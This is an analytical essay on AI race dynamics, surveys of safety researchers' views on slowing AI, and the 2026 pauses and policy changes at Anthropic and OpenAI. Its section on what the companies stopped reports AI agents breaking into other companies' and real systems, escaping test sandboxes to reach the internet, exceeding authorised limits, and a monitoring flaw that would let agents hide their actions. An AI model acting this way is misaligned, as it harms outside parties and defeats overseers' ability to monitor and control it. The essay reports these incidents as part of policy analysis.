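Karnofsky thinks too many people in AI don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks and some may not care. If Anthropic left the race, he expects its rivals would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and to hire people who want to work at the frontier. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the heads of other companies might be privately more worried than they admitted. Karnofsky doubted it, and said he would be astonished if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people developing AI in China secretly wanted to slow down.

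Fourteen months later, Musk was among those who publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. This is weak evidence that Karnofsky was too pessimistic, since a public message of support requires almost no sacrifice and the slowdown Amodei wanted was much milder than Karnofsky's pause.

Rivals also don't have to be willing if governments can compel them. Karnofsky himself says that nobody can get the risk really low without rules that apply to every company. Carlsmith calls coordination and enforcement a clear solution in principle. Both men are making a forecast about politics, not claiming that superintelligence will come whatever people do. People who treat a treaty as hopeless make it less likely by not working for one.

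Karnofsky sees one situation in which the leading companies might be able to agree among themselves to pause. If all of them had promised to pause under certain conditions, and each was going ahead only because the others might, they could say so openly and try to stop together. Refusal by one or two companies would be enough to prevent it.

### Whether each entrant speeds up the race

Karnofsky expects that if everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because others would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown but thinks the loss of safety work would outweigh it.

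Wiblin pointed out that this may have been less true in the past. In 2019 the main labs were OpenAI and DeepMind, and Anthropic joined them in 2021. People worried about AGI led all three, so they might have responded to each other's restraint. Karnofsky agrees that leaving would have slowed progress more then, but only moderately, and doubts that anyone would have made good use of the extra time. Carlsmith acknowledges that Anthropic's researchers did a meaningful amount to speed up AI, including through Amodei's work on early versions of GPT. People worried about AI therefore helped create some of the competition that now makes it look inevitable.

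The result in the invented example also changes if several groups follow the same reasoning. Suppose a second careful laboratory enters. Its competition adds another 3 points of risk, but its safety research removes only 1, because the first laboratory has already found most of the useful methods. The risk returns to 30%, so the two laboratories together have not reduced it, even though both do excellent safety research.

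What the staff would otherwise be doing matters just as much. If they could remove 3 points by working in universities and governments, without adding to the competition, the risk would be 27%, lower than the 28% they achieve by running a laboratory. Carlsmith mentions this problem in a footnote to his claim that he would feel worse about a world without Anthropic. Karnofsky replies that some of the work needs a competitive company. Such a company can make a safety method cheap enough for rivals to copy, attract staff by being responsible so that rivals have to improve too, and learn how powerful models behave when millions of people use them.

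Nobody has measured the harm or the benefit of Anthropic building AI, and the two could easily be similar in size. Both depend on how rivals would have behaved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. A well-informed person could sincerely conclude that Anthropic makes things better or that it makes them worse.

### Acting as you wish everyone would act

Some critics object to joining the race regardless of the effects of doing so, because they think people should act as they would want everyone in their position to act. One piece of litter makes no difference to a park, but the park fills with rubbish if everyone reasons that way. On this view, each laboratory should stop because everyone would be safer if all of them did.

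Some decision theorists argue, more precisely, that if other people reason as you do, they will probably reach the same decision, so you should choose as if deciding for all of you. In a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike, each should cooperate, because the other will then almost certainly cooperate too.

Carlsmith answers, in another footnote, that some competitors say they would carry on regardless of what anyone else did. Their decisions don't follow the same reasoning as his, so he can't infer anything about theirs from his own decision to stop. Karnofsky accepts the principle for littering but gives the same reply about AI. He says that if you fight back against tigers that attack you in the wilderness, you haven't betrayed an agreement with them.

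This is a good reply to the claim that if one laboratory held back, the others would too. But several careful laboratories may still reason alike, and they should ask what would happen if they all left together. Carlsmith's footnote doesn't settle that question. Karnofsky addresses it with a thought experiment in which all the worried people stay away, and his answer depends on his estimate that this would slow progress only slightly.

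The reply gives a reason why a company needn't stop alone, but no reason for it to oppose a law that would stop its rivals too. Carlsmith accepts this and says Anthropic should be ready to support and join the right kind of effort to prevent anyone from building superintelligence too soon. He also warns that people can use inevitability as an excuse when they really "want to be part of the action".

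### A researcher who has no rivals

Suppose Carlsmith has a colleague who does the same work and gives the same estimates of risk, but scores survival with advanced AI at 150. Suppose also that every rival disappears and Anthropic could build superintelligence at a 25% risk of extinction. If the only alternative were never to build it, she would go ahead, because 0.75 × 150 is 112.5, which is more than the 100 for never building it. Carlsmith would not build it at anything like that risk, because the only justification he accepts depends on there being rivals.

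A researcher who wants advanced AI for its benefits to people might still wait several years for safety research, which is often the best choice in Bostrom's models. But her reason for building it doesn't depend on competition, which only affects when she thinks it should be built.

If someone offered them an enforceable halt, she would ask how many years it would delay cures, and might oppose it. Carlsmith would mainly want to know whether the halt would work and whether it would give someone too much power.

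## How common each view is among safety researchers

Nobody knows how many safety researchers resemble Carlsmith and how many resemble his imaginary colleague, who would want superintelligence even if no rival were building it. In the few surveys of the field, most respondents wanted AI development to go more slowly. But the samples were small and came largely from the organisers' own circles. The published results also don't show whether respondents wanted delay because they feared the danger or because they cared less about the benefits.

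### "Eventually, but not soon"

Severin Field asked the most direct question about AGI in his survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He ran the survey during a fellowship at ERA, a Cambridge programme for AI safety researchers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Most of the safety researchers who took part came from the ERA fellowship.

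Field defined AGI as AI systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", which is a higher bar than most definitions set. He asked respondents which statement best described their position on when to build it:

- We should never build it.
- Eventually, but not soon.
- Soon, though not at full speed.
- At full speed, with systems that keep getting more powerful and general.

The safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry varied more, and 36% of them preferred rapid development.

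These groups were tiny. Field writes that safety researchers made up 9.3% of his respondents, which would be about ten people out of 111. But only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, and the percentages he gives for each occupation fit a total of 86, which gives eight safety researchers and 14 people from industry. So "mostly" means at least five of the eight safety researchers, and 36% means five of the 14 people from industry. Field didn't pick his respondents at random, but even if he had, and five of the eight researchers had chosen an answer, the true share in the whole field could be anywhere from about a quarter to about nine in ten.

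He also asked people to rate statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the claim that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while academics averaged 2.9. On the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, the averages were 1.6 and 3.3. Across the whole sample, people who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the claim about turning off an AI, and people who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

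Preferences about pace go together with causal beliefs, as you would expect if the disagreement were mainly about facts. The preferences could also shape the beliefs, since someone who badly wants AGI has a motive to believe that people can switch it off. Field didn't measure how much anyone wanted the benefits. He had each respondent read a short text about AI, and their views shifted little, if at all. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether evidence can change minds, but the result gives no sign that agreement is close.

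### Two-thirds for pausing or slowing

A larger sample comes from AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that the company surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong and promised to give $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible participant. Most respondents were under 30, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

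Roughly two-thirds seemed to support "pausing or slowing AI development", a phrase that covers policies as different as Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown and a demand to stop all large training runs immediately.

Most respondents disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done". Most also disagreed that making AI more capable and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals". However, they expected their colleagues to agree with both statements. Insiders' impressions of what the field thinks may therefore be unreliable, at least on this subject.

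Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents saw little harm in such research because capabilities were advancing so fast that alignment work could hardly speed them up. A researcher motivated by AI's benefits would have a simpler reason to disagree, because she wants AI to become both safer and more capable. Someone like Carlsmith could disagree because he thinks the added safety is worth a little extra speed. The responses are consistent with all three explanations.

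The same survey came closest to measuring values, using a standard questionnaire about morality. Respondents scored high on compassion and low on respect for tradition, and their scores for liberty were spread widely around the middle. A compassionate person could be in either camp, wanting to hurry cures or to prevent a disaster. Liberty might matter more, because a halt needs enforcement. AE Studio released the anonymous data, so anyone could check whether the respondents who care most about liberty also oppose a pause.

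Some respondents may not have been alignment researchers in any strong sense. The donations AE Studio lists total $3,720, enough for 93 people at $40 each, and 37 of those people chose AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money at the time. One respondent later said they had taken part largely to raise money for the camp and weren't sure they had done enough alignment research to count.

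That respondent also found in the data that about 55% of people who had published a paper supported pausing, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. AE Studio's team didn't dispute this, and the numbers are plausible. If they come from the same question as the two-thirds figure, about 52 respondents had published and 72 hadn't. With groups of that size, a true gap as small as 3 points or as large as 37 could look like 20 by chance. Support was probably lower among published researchers, but a majority of them still supported pausing.

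AE Studio's survey is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 most respondents didn't expect AGI within five years. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22% thought AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Apparently nobody has asked alignment researchers AE Studio's questions again. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is more recent, but its signature count doesn't show how many researchers read it and declined to sign.

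### The Summit on Existential Security

In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey about AI risk. The organisers published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

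These risk estimates reflect respondents' values as well as their predictions, because respondents had to decide for themselves what counts as disempowerment. One would not count a future without humans as we know them if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it. Another wondered how much control most people have over their lives even now. Two people could expect the same future but give different probabilities because only one of them thinks humanity would have lost something essential.

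The published results don't cover why respondents work on AI safety or how fast they want AI to develop, and the 25% figure doesn't show either. In Bostrom's basic model, an average person facing a 25% risk should want to launch superintelligence at once if the risk is falling by 2% a year, and to wait about two and a half years if it is falling by 10%. Someone who gives weight to future generations might estimate the same 25% risk and want to wait for decades.

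The question closest to policy was where the field should put more effort. Respondents most often picked advocacy and policy work, and only 15% picked technical safety research. But advocacy could mean calling for a halt, stricter testing or better security at laboratories, so the answers don't show which policies respondents favor. One respondent complained that slowing or pausing AI should have been its own category, and would have given it much more support.

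Several people objected to how the organisers reported the results. One critic said that the guests came mainly from one circle of like-minded organisations, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. The organisers had also recommended essays arguing that people might use AI to seize power, and then found that 43 of the 59 wanted more work on that danger. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays, and that the survey was partly a response to existing disagreements.

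Another critic said such a meeting might leave out several groups, including people close to Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, campaigners for a pause, machine learning academics, and people around Anthropic, whom he described as more favourable to racing. One guest thought about half of the groups he listed had been decently represented. This is a serious problem for counting the two camps, because the missing people may include some of the strongest supporters of both restraint and building.

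### AI researchers in general

Much larger surveys of people who work on AI can't show what safety researchers think, because most respondents don't work on safety. But one contains the best question so far about pace. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016, asks them which worldwide pace of AI progress over the next five years would leave them "most optimistic for humanity's future". It tells them to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally", so they can choose a slower pace without worrying that a rival will get ahead.

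*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers from autumn 2023, when 2,778 people took part in the survey overall. The next edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes them.

| Preferred rate of progress | 2023 | December 2024 |
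|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% | About 25% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 38% | 34% |

About a third of AI researchers wanted slower progress in both years, although more of them wanted it much slower in the second. Over the same period, their median estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16% to 18%, so opinion about the risk probably changed less than the median did. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one to the next when only a few of them change their minds. The smaller shift in opinion may help explain why the share who wanted slower progress stayed about the same.

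Only about 10% of the nearly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. As Portfolio notes, the sample probably contains too few employees of frontier laboratories, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

These researchers were half as likely to want slower progress as the alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample. The comparison is rough, since the questions were worded differently and the alignment researchers volunteered through a forum where people worry a lot about AI. But a gap in this direction is unsurprising, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into safety work, and the work may then make them more worried.

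The largest survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found less alarm. It reports the views of 4,260 researchers who answered in June and July 2024. The team, at University College London, had invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers. Its stated response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, but only about 4% of those invited gave usable answers.

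Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When the team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment or control. Far more mentioned people misusing AI, on purpose or by mistake.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts surveys for asking researchers to put probabilities on extinction, as if they had special knowledge of the future. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about such outcomes in four different ways in 2023 and got similar results. Both sets of results can be right, because a researcher may think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, as at least half of those in the 2024 edition did, and still worry more day to day about fraud and fake news.

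The London team also found that 51% of its respondents thought AGI was inevitable. These respondents were more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, though only 5% of them did, compared with 1% of the rest.

Opinion may have shifted since these surveys. Playtech reported that nearly 40% of the 103 researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describes the same poll, but says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. With so few respondents, either figure could easily be ten points too high or too low, so the poll can't show whether support for a slowdown has grown.

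### What the answers leave out

Field's option "Eventually, but not soon" would suit almost everyone in this comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares could choose it, since they want superintelligence after decades of preparation, and so could Carlsmith. A researcher who is impatient for cures could also choose it if she thinks nine years of safety work would greatly improve her chance of living to receive them. Field's other options describe people who never want AGI and people who want it at full speed, and few safety researchers belong to either group.

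Support for a pause is just as hard to interpret, since people signed the 2023 pause letter for different reasons. Interviews can reveal more about people's motives. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) covers interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research released in autumn 2026 with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. That explains why he stays, but not whether he wants superintelligence to be built. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that it has too many people from safety teams, so the interviews can't show how common each motive is.

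### Questions that would separate motive from risk

A better survey would ask what people want separately from what they expect to happen. Three questions would do most of the work:

1. Suppose you knew that superintelligence would do what its users intended, and that nobody could use it to kill large numbers of people or seize power. Would you want people to build it as soon as possible, within a few decades, much later or never?
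2. Suppose only one group could ever build superintelligence, and it had to do so next year or not at all. What is the highest probability of human extinction at which you would want it to go ahead?
3. If that group did go ahead next year, what do you think the probability of human extinction would be?

The first question removes the danger, so the answer shows how much someone wants the technology for its own sake or for its benefits. The second removes competition and asks for what Aaronson calls the Faust parameter. Only the third asks for a forecast. Here is how three invented researchers might reply:

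| | If it were safe | Highest acceptable risk | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | As soon as possible | 5% | 2% |
| Ben | As soon as possible | 5% | 40% |
| Chloe | Much later | 0.1% | 40% |

Ben and Chloe would both support a pause, and both could tell Field "eventually, but not soon". But Ben shares the values of Ana, who would build superintelligence next year. If better safety research convinced everyone that the risk was only 2%, Ben would join her and Chloe would still refuse. If a survey found mostly people like Ben, that would suggest safety researchers disagree about facts, but if it found many like Chloe, better evidence could probably settle only part of the argument.

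The second question doesn't measure patience, because the group has no option to wait. Half of the respondents could get a version in which the group can also launch 30 years later, at a tenth of the risk. Respondents who care mainly about people who are ill now would be more tempted to launch early than those who count future generations.

Small changes in wording can also change the answers substantially. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042. Others, asked about every occupation instead, gave even odds for 2098. The organisers of a new survey should therefore randomly assign people to different versions of each question. They should also promise anonymity, since laboratory employees may hesitate to say they wish their laboratory didn't exist.

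Finding researchers to survey would be harder than writing the questions, because no complete list of safety researchers exists. The organisers could combine the staff lists of laboratories and institutes with the names of people who wrote recent safety papers, choose names at random, and report how many people from each group refused. About 400 replies would reduce the margin of sampling error to five percentage points, provided that the people who answered were like those who didn't.

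## What laboratories and staff did when safety was costly

It's easy to say in a survey that you would put safety first, because answering requires no sacrifice. A company's actions are better evidence when safety means giving up money, time or its lead over rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced such choices in 2026. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause in February, yet by the end of November both companies had stopped or delayed important work several times.

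### The promise to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a voluntary plan for avoiding catastrophes. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company defined levels of capability and the safeguards needed to keep the risk at each level acceptable. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company accepted that this system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its safety procedures.

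If a new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the rules for that level of capability required Anthropic to protect the model from skilled thieves. If the protection wasn't ready, Anthropic would have had to stop training stronger models, however close its rivals were.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this requirement. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with some outside review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

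Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. It also argued in the new policy that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe", as quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*. Carlsmith and Karnofsky give much the same reason for working at Anthropic.

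The argument is coherent, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and competition is the main reason it would. So Anthropic dropped the promise in roughly the circumstances where outsiders had the most reason to want it kept.

People disagree about how firm the promise had been. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the LessWrong forum, concedes that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning making a commitment it couldn't later abandon, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. They had said so when he asked about a separate promise not to push AI capabilities forward, which he thought the company had broken. The employees disputed that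 this other promise existed and told him to hold Anthropic to the scaling policy instead.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer gave any weight to laboratories' safety commitments. The change shows at least that Anthropic's willingness to stop depended on its position in the race. It doesn't show that Anthropic would never stop, and within months the company was delaying work it had no formal duty to delay.

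### What the companies stopped in 2026

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | About four months | Its own decision |
| August | OpenAI | Some training for deployment, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | Its agents had broken into another company's systems |
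| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Its models had broken into real systems during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had gained limited internet access |
| September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits |
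| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse | Fear of misuse |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI gave the details of its August pause in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety. Anthropic described its own August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

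The pauses of August and September show that both companies will interrupt valuable work when something goes wrong, but a purely commercial company might have done the same. If its agents had just broken into someone else's computers, its managers might be frightened or expect lawsuits, and they would need to find the fault before it caused more trouble.

OpenAI used its September pause for repairs. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed test environments, and the agents found ways to move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. Outsiders could confirm only part of the improvement. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents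 could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of its Astra model had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. In the same week, Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow down if rivals did too. Slower training would free chips to serve paying customers, so the shortage could have made caution easier.

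Anthropic's pretraining delay in November is better evidence of its priorities because, if Amodei's account is right, no incident forced it. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Rivals weren't waiting; Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

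Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives a less flattering account. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. The company had told investors about the delay in October, in a list of risks to the business. Nobody outside the company had seen the original start date, and Anthropic alone would decide when its security was good enough. Its products had appeared on time, including two new models 10 days before the listing. Even this critic believes Anthropic did move the date, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

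Anthropic's share price rose by 7% or 8% on the morning of the announcement. This is only weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

Anthropic probably sacrificed more by holding back Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. He was writing months later and defending the company's record. Still, a company that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to wait so long to claim the credit.

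### The staff letter

"Pacing the Frontier," which employees published in July, devoted a single sentence to the benefits of AI: "AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed." It then warned that leading companies believed they might soon automate AI research, and that nobody could predict how much this would speed up progress. The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and rules needed to control the pace, but they didn't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

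A copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatures at the end of the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence signed by name, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within a day or so, which made signing less risky for their staff. But nearly a quarter of the first signers had still signed anonymously, so some of them probably thought that signing could harm them.

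### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes much more about the benefits than the staff did. He begins with his father, who died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later, and his own survival of an early-stage cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. He still thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He argues that if nobody in his position builds it, people will lose those benefits or authoritarian governments will get the technology first.

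Two developments had persuaded him to slow down. AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and he thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He also learned from the summer's break-ins that large groups of agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

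He proposed that outside evaluators should work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies should agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments should seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Evaluators come first because companies can't rely on each other's promises to slow down unless somebody can verify those promises.

Amodei says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't plan or deceive in any significant way. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks an extra year or two of research on capable models could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists ways he would use the time, including more careful operations, better tests and research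 into what happens inside a model. His view resembles Bostrom's advice to pause late, when there is a capable system to study.

Amodei writes that under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members favor much more restraint, uses the word more broadly. Its *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers build AI above a given level of capability. A government could do that by delaying such systems for many years, so people who support pacing may want very different things.

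In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He added that he believed people could build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This new promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Under the old scaling policy, outsiders could at least compare a model's abilities with the safeguards the company had said such a model would need.

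### How much time the steps would gain

Amodei also made his proposals more specific in his second essay. He wants Congress to require a waiting period before companies can use a much more capable model to improve future models. The wait would begin at 60–90 days, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic would start by waiting 14 days, except for safety research.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what these steps would achieve. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Applying the longer wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay it by about two months. Both estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

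The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so its scientists could keep improving their methods, and the run that started in January would make up much of the lost time.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be half of it. But Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety research, and six weeks is only about a tenth of one year. A delay can therefore use up much of Anthropic's lead and still gain very little time for everyone else. Accepting that loss is evidence of the company's motives, but the benefit of a delay depends mostly on whether rivals slow down too.

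Häggström had compared the September essay to a proposal to slow from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. "You need to stop the car!" he wrote. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. Even if Anthropic trained six more generations of Claude, as he supposes, and waited 14 days each time, the waits would total only 84 days.

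Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. He thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. Amodei expects careful companies to make the risks "very small", and seems to think this will take less time. They agree that an authoritarian government shouldn't win a race to superintelligence, so much of their disagreement is about how long safety research will take.

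OpenAI answered within hours of the second essay. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems could exceed human abilities. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded their understanding. Companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and society could raise the limits as safety improved.

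This looks like the approval system Carlsmith prefers, except that Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce it. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and misses some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI published. The company said its pause had hurt it competitively, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were taking similar care.

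### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and of caring more about beating each other than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

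Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". According to NDTV, he left before his shares had vested. He probably gave up a lot of money by doing so, since Anthropic was preparing to go public. That makes it hard to believe he was trying to promote the company.

Neither Coxon's sacrifice nor his employers' later conduct settles whether he was right about them. Shortly before his sacrifice, Anthropic had said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", and both companies went on to delay work that autumn. But a company can take expensive precautions and still care most about winning. Coxon had seen how managers behaved in private, though in about two years at one company and less at another, he would have seen only some of their decisions.

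Amodei published his first essay four days after the resignation. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought the publicity had prepared people to take the essay seriously. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators too, and Musk posted a short message of support. But Trump refused to slow down, and Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China.

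### Four explanations for the same conduct

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Companies make sacrifices before an incident, without an audience, and accept rules that bind them | Anthropic holding back Mythos; Amodei's support for strong state laws | Anthropic dropping its promise when competition grew |
| Commercial interest | Companies choose cheap steps, publicise them at useful moments and protect current sales | The dropped promise; an essay soon after the share listing | Anthropic giving up months of its lead with Mythos |
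| Selection by hiring | Staff honestly believe that careful building helps, and those who doubt it stay away or leave | A staff letter about pacing, not a halt; Coxon's departure | Colleagues who agreed with Coxon and stayed |
| Fear of regulation | Companies act when lawmakers threaten them, and seek milder rules | The timing of Amodei's September essay | The pauses in August; Amodei's request for strict laws |

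These explanations can all be true at once. A chief executive can believe in the danger, benefit from looking responsible, employ people who share his outlook and worry about Congress.

Commercial interest can explain more than it first seems to. An AI that ignores its limits can lead to lawsuits and lost customers, so OpenAI had business reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Better security also protects Anthropic's models from theft. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that companies were calling for a slower pace while raising money to build faster. An investor who believed those calls might well hesitate to fund faster development.

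Hiring can produce a misleading consensus even if everyone is honest. Suppose there are 1,000 qualified researchers, and half put the risk of catastrophe at 5% while the other half put it at 40%. Half of the first group would work at a frontier laboratory, but only a tenth of the second. The laboratory gets 250 people from the first group and 50 from the second, whose average estimate is about 11%, compared with 22.5% for all 1,000. If a fifth of the more worried employees then leave every year and nobody else does, the laboratory's average falls to about 8% in three years. These figures are invented, but the laboratory's average will be too low whenever worried people are less likely to join or more likely to leave.

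Amodei says many of the people he hires at Anthropic chose the company for some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the employers they turned down. In his account, other companies then become more interested in that practice. He calls this use of competition part of a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise the practice to seem a good fit, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

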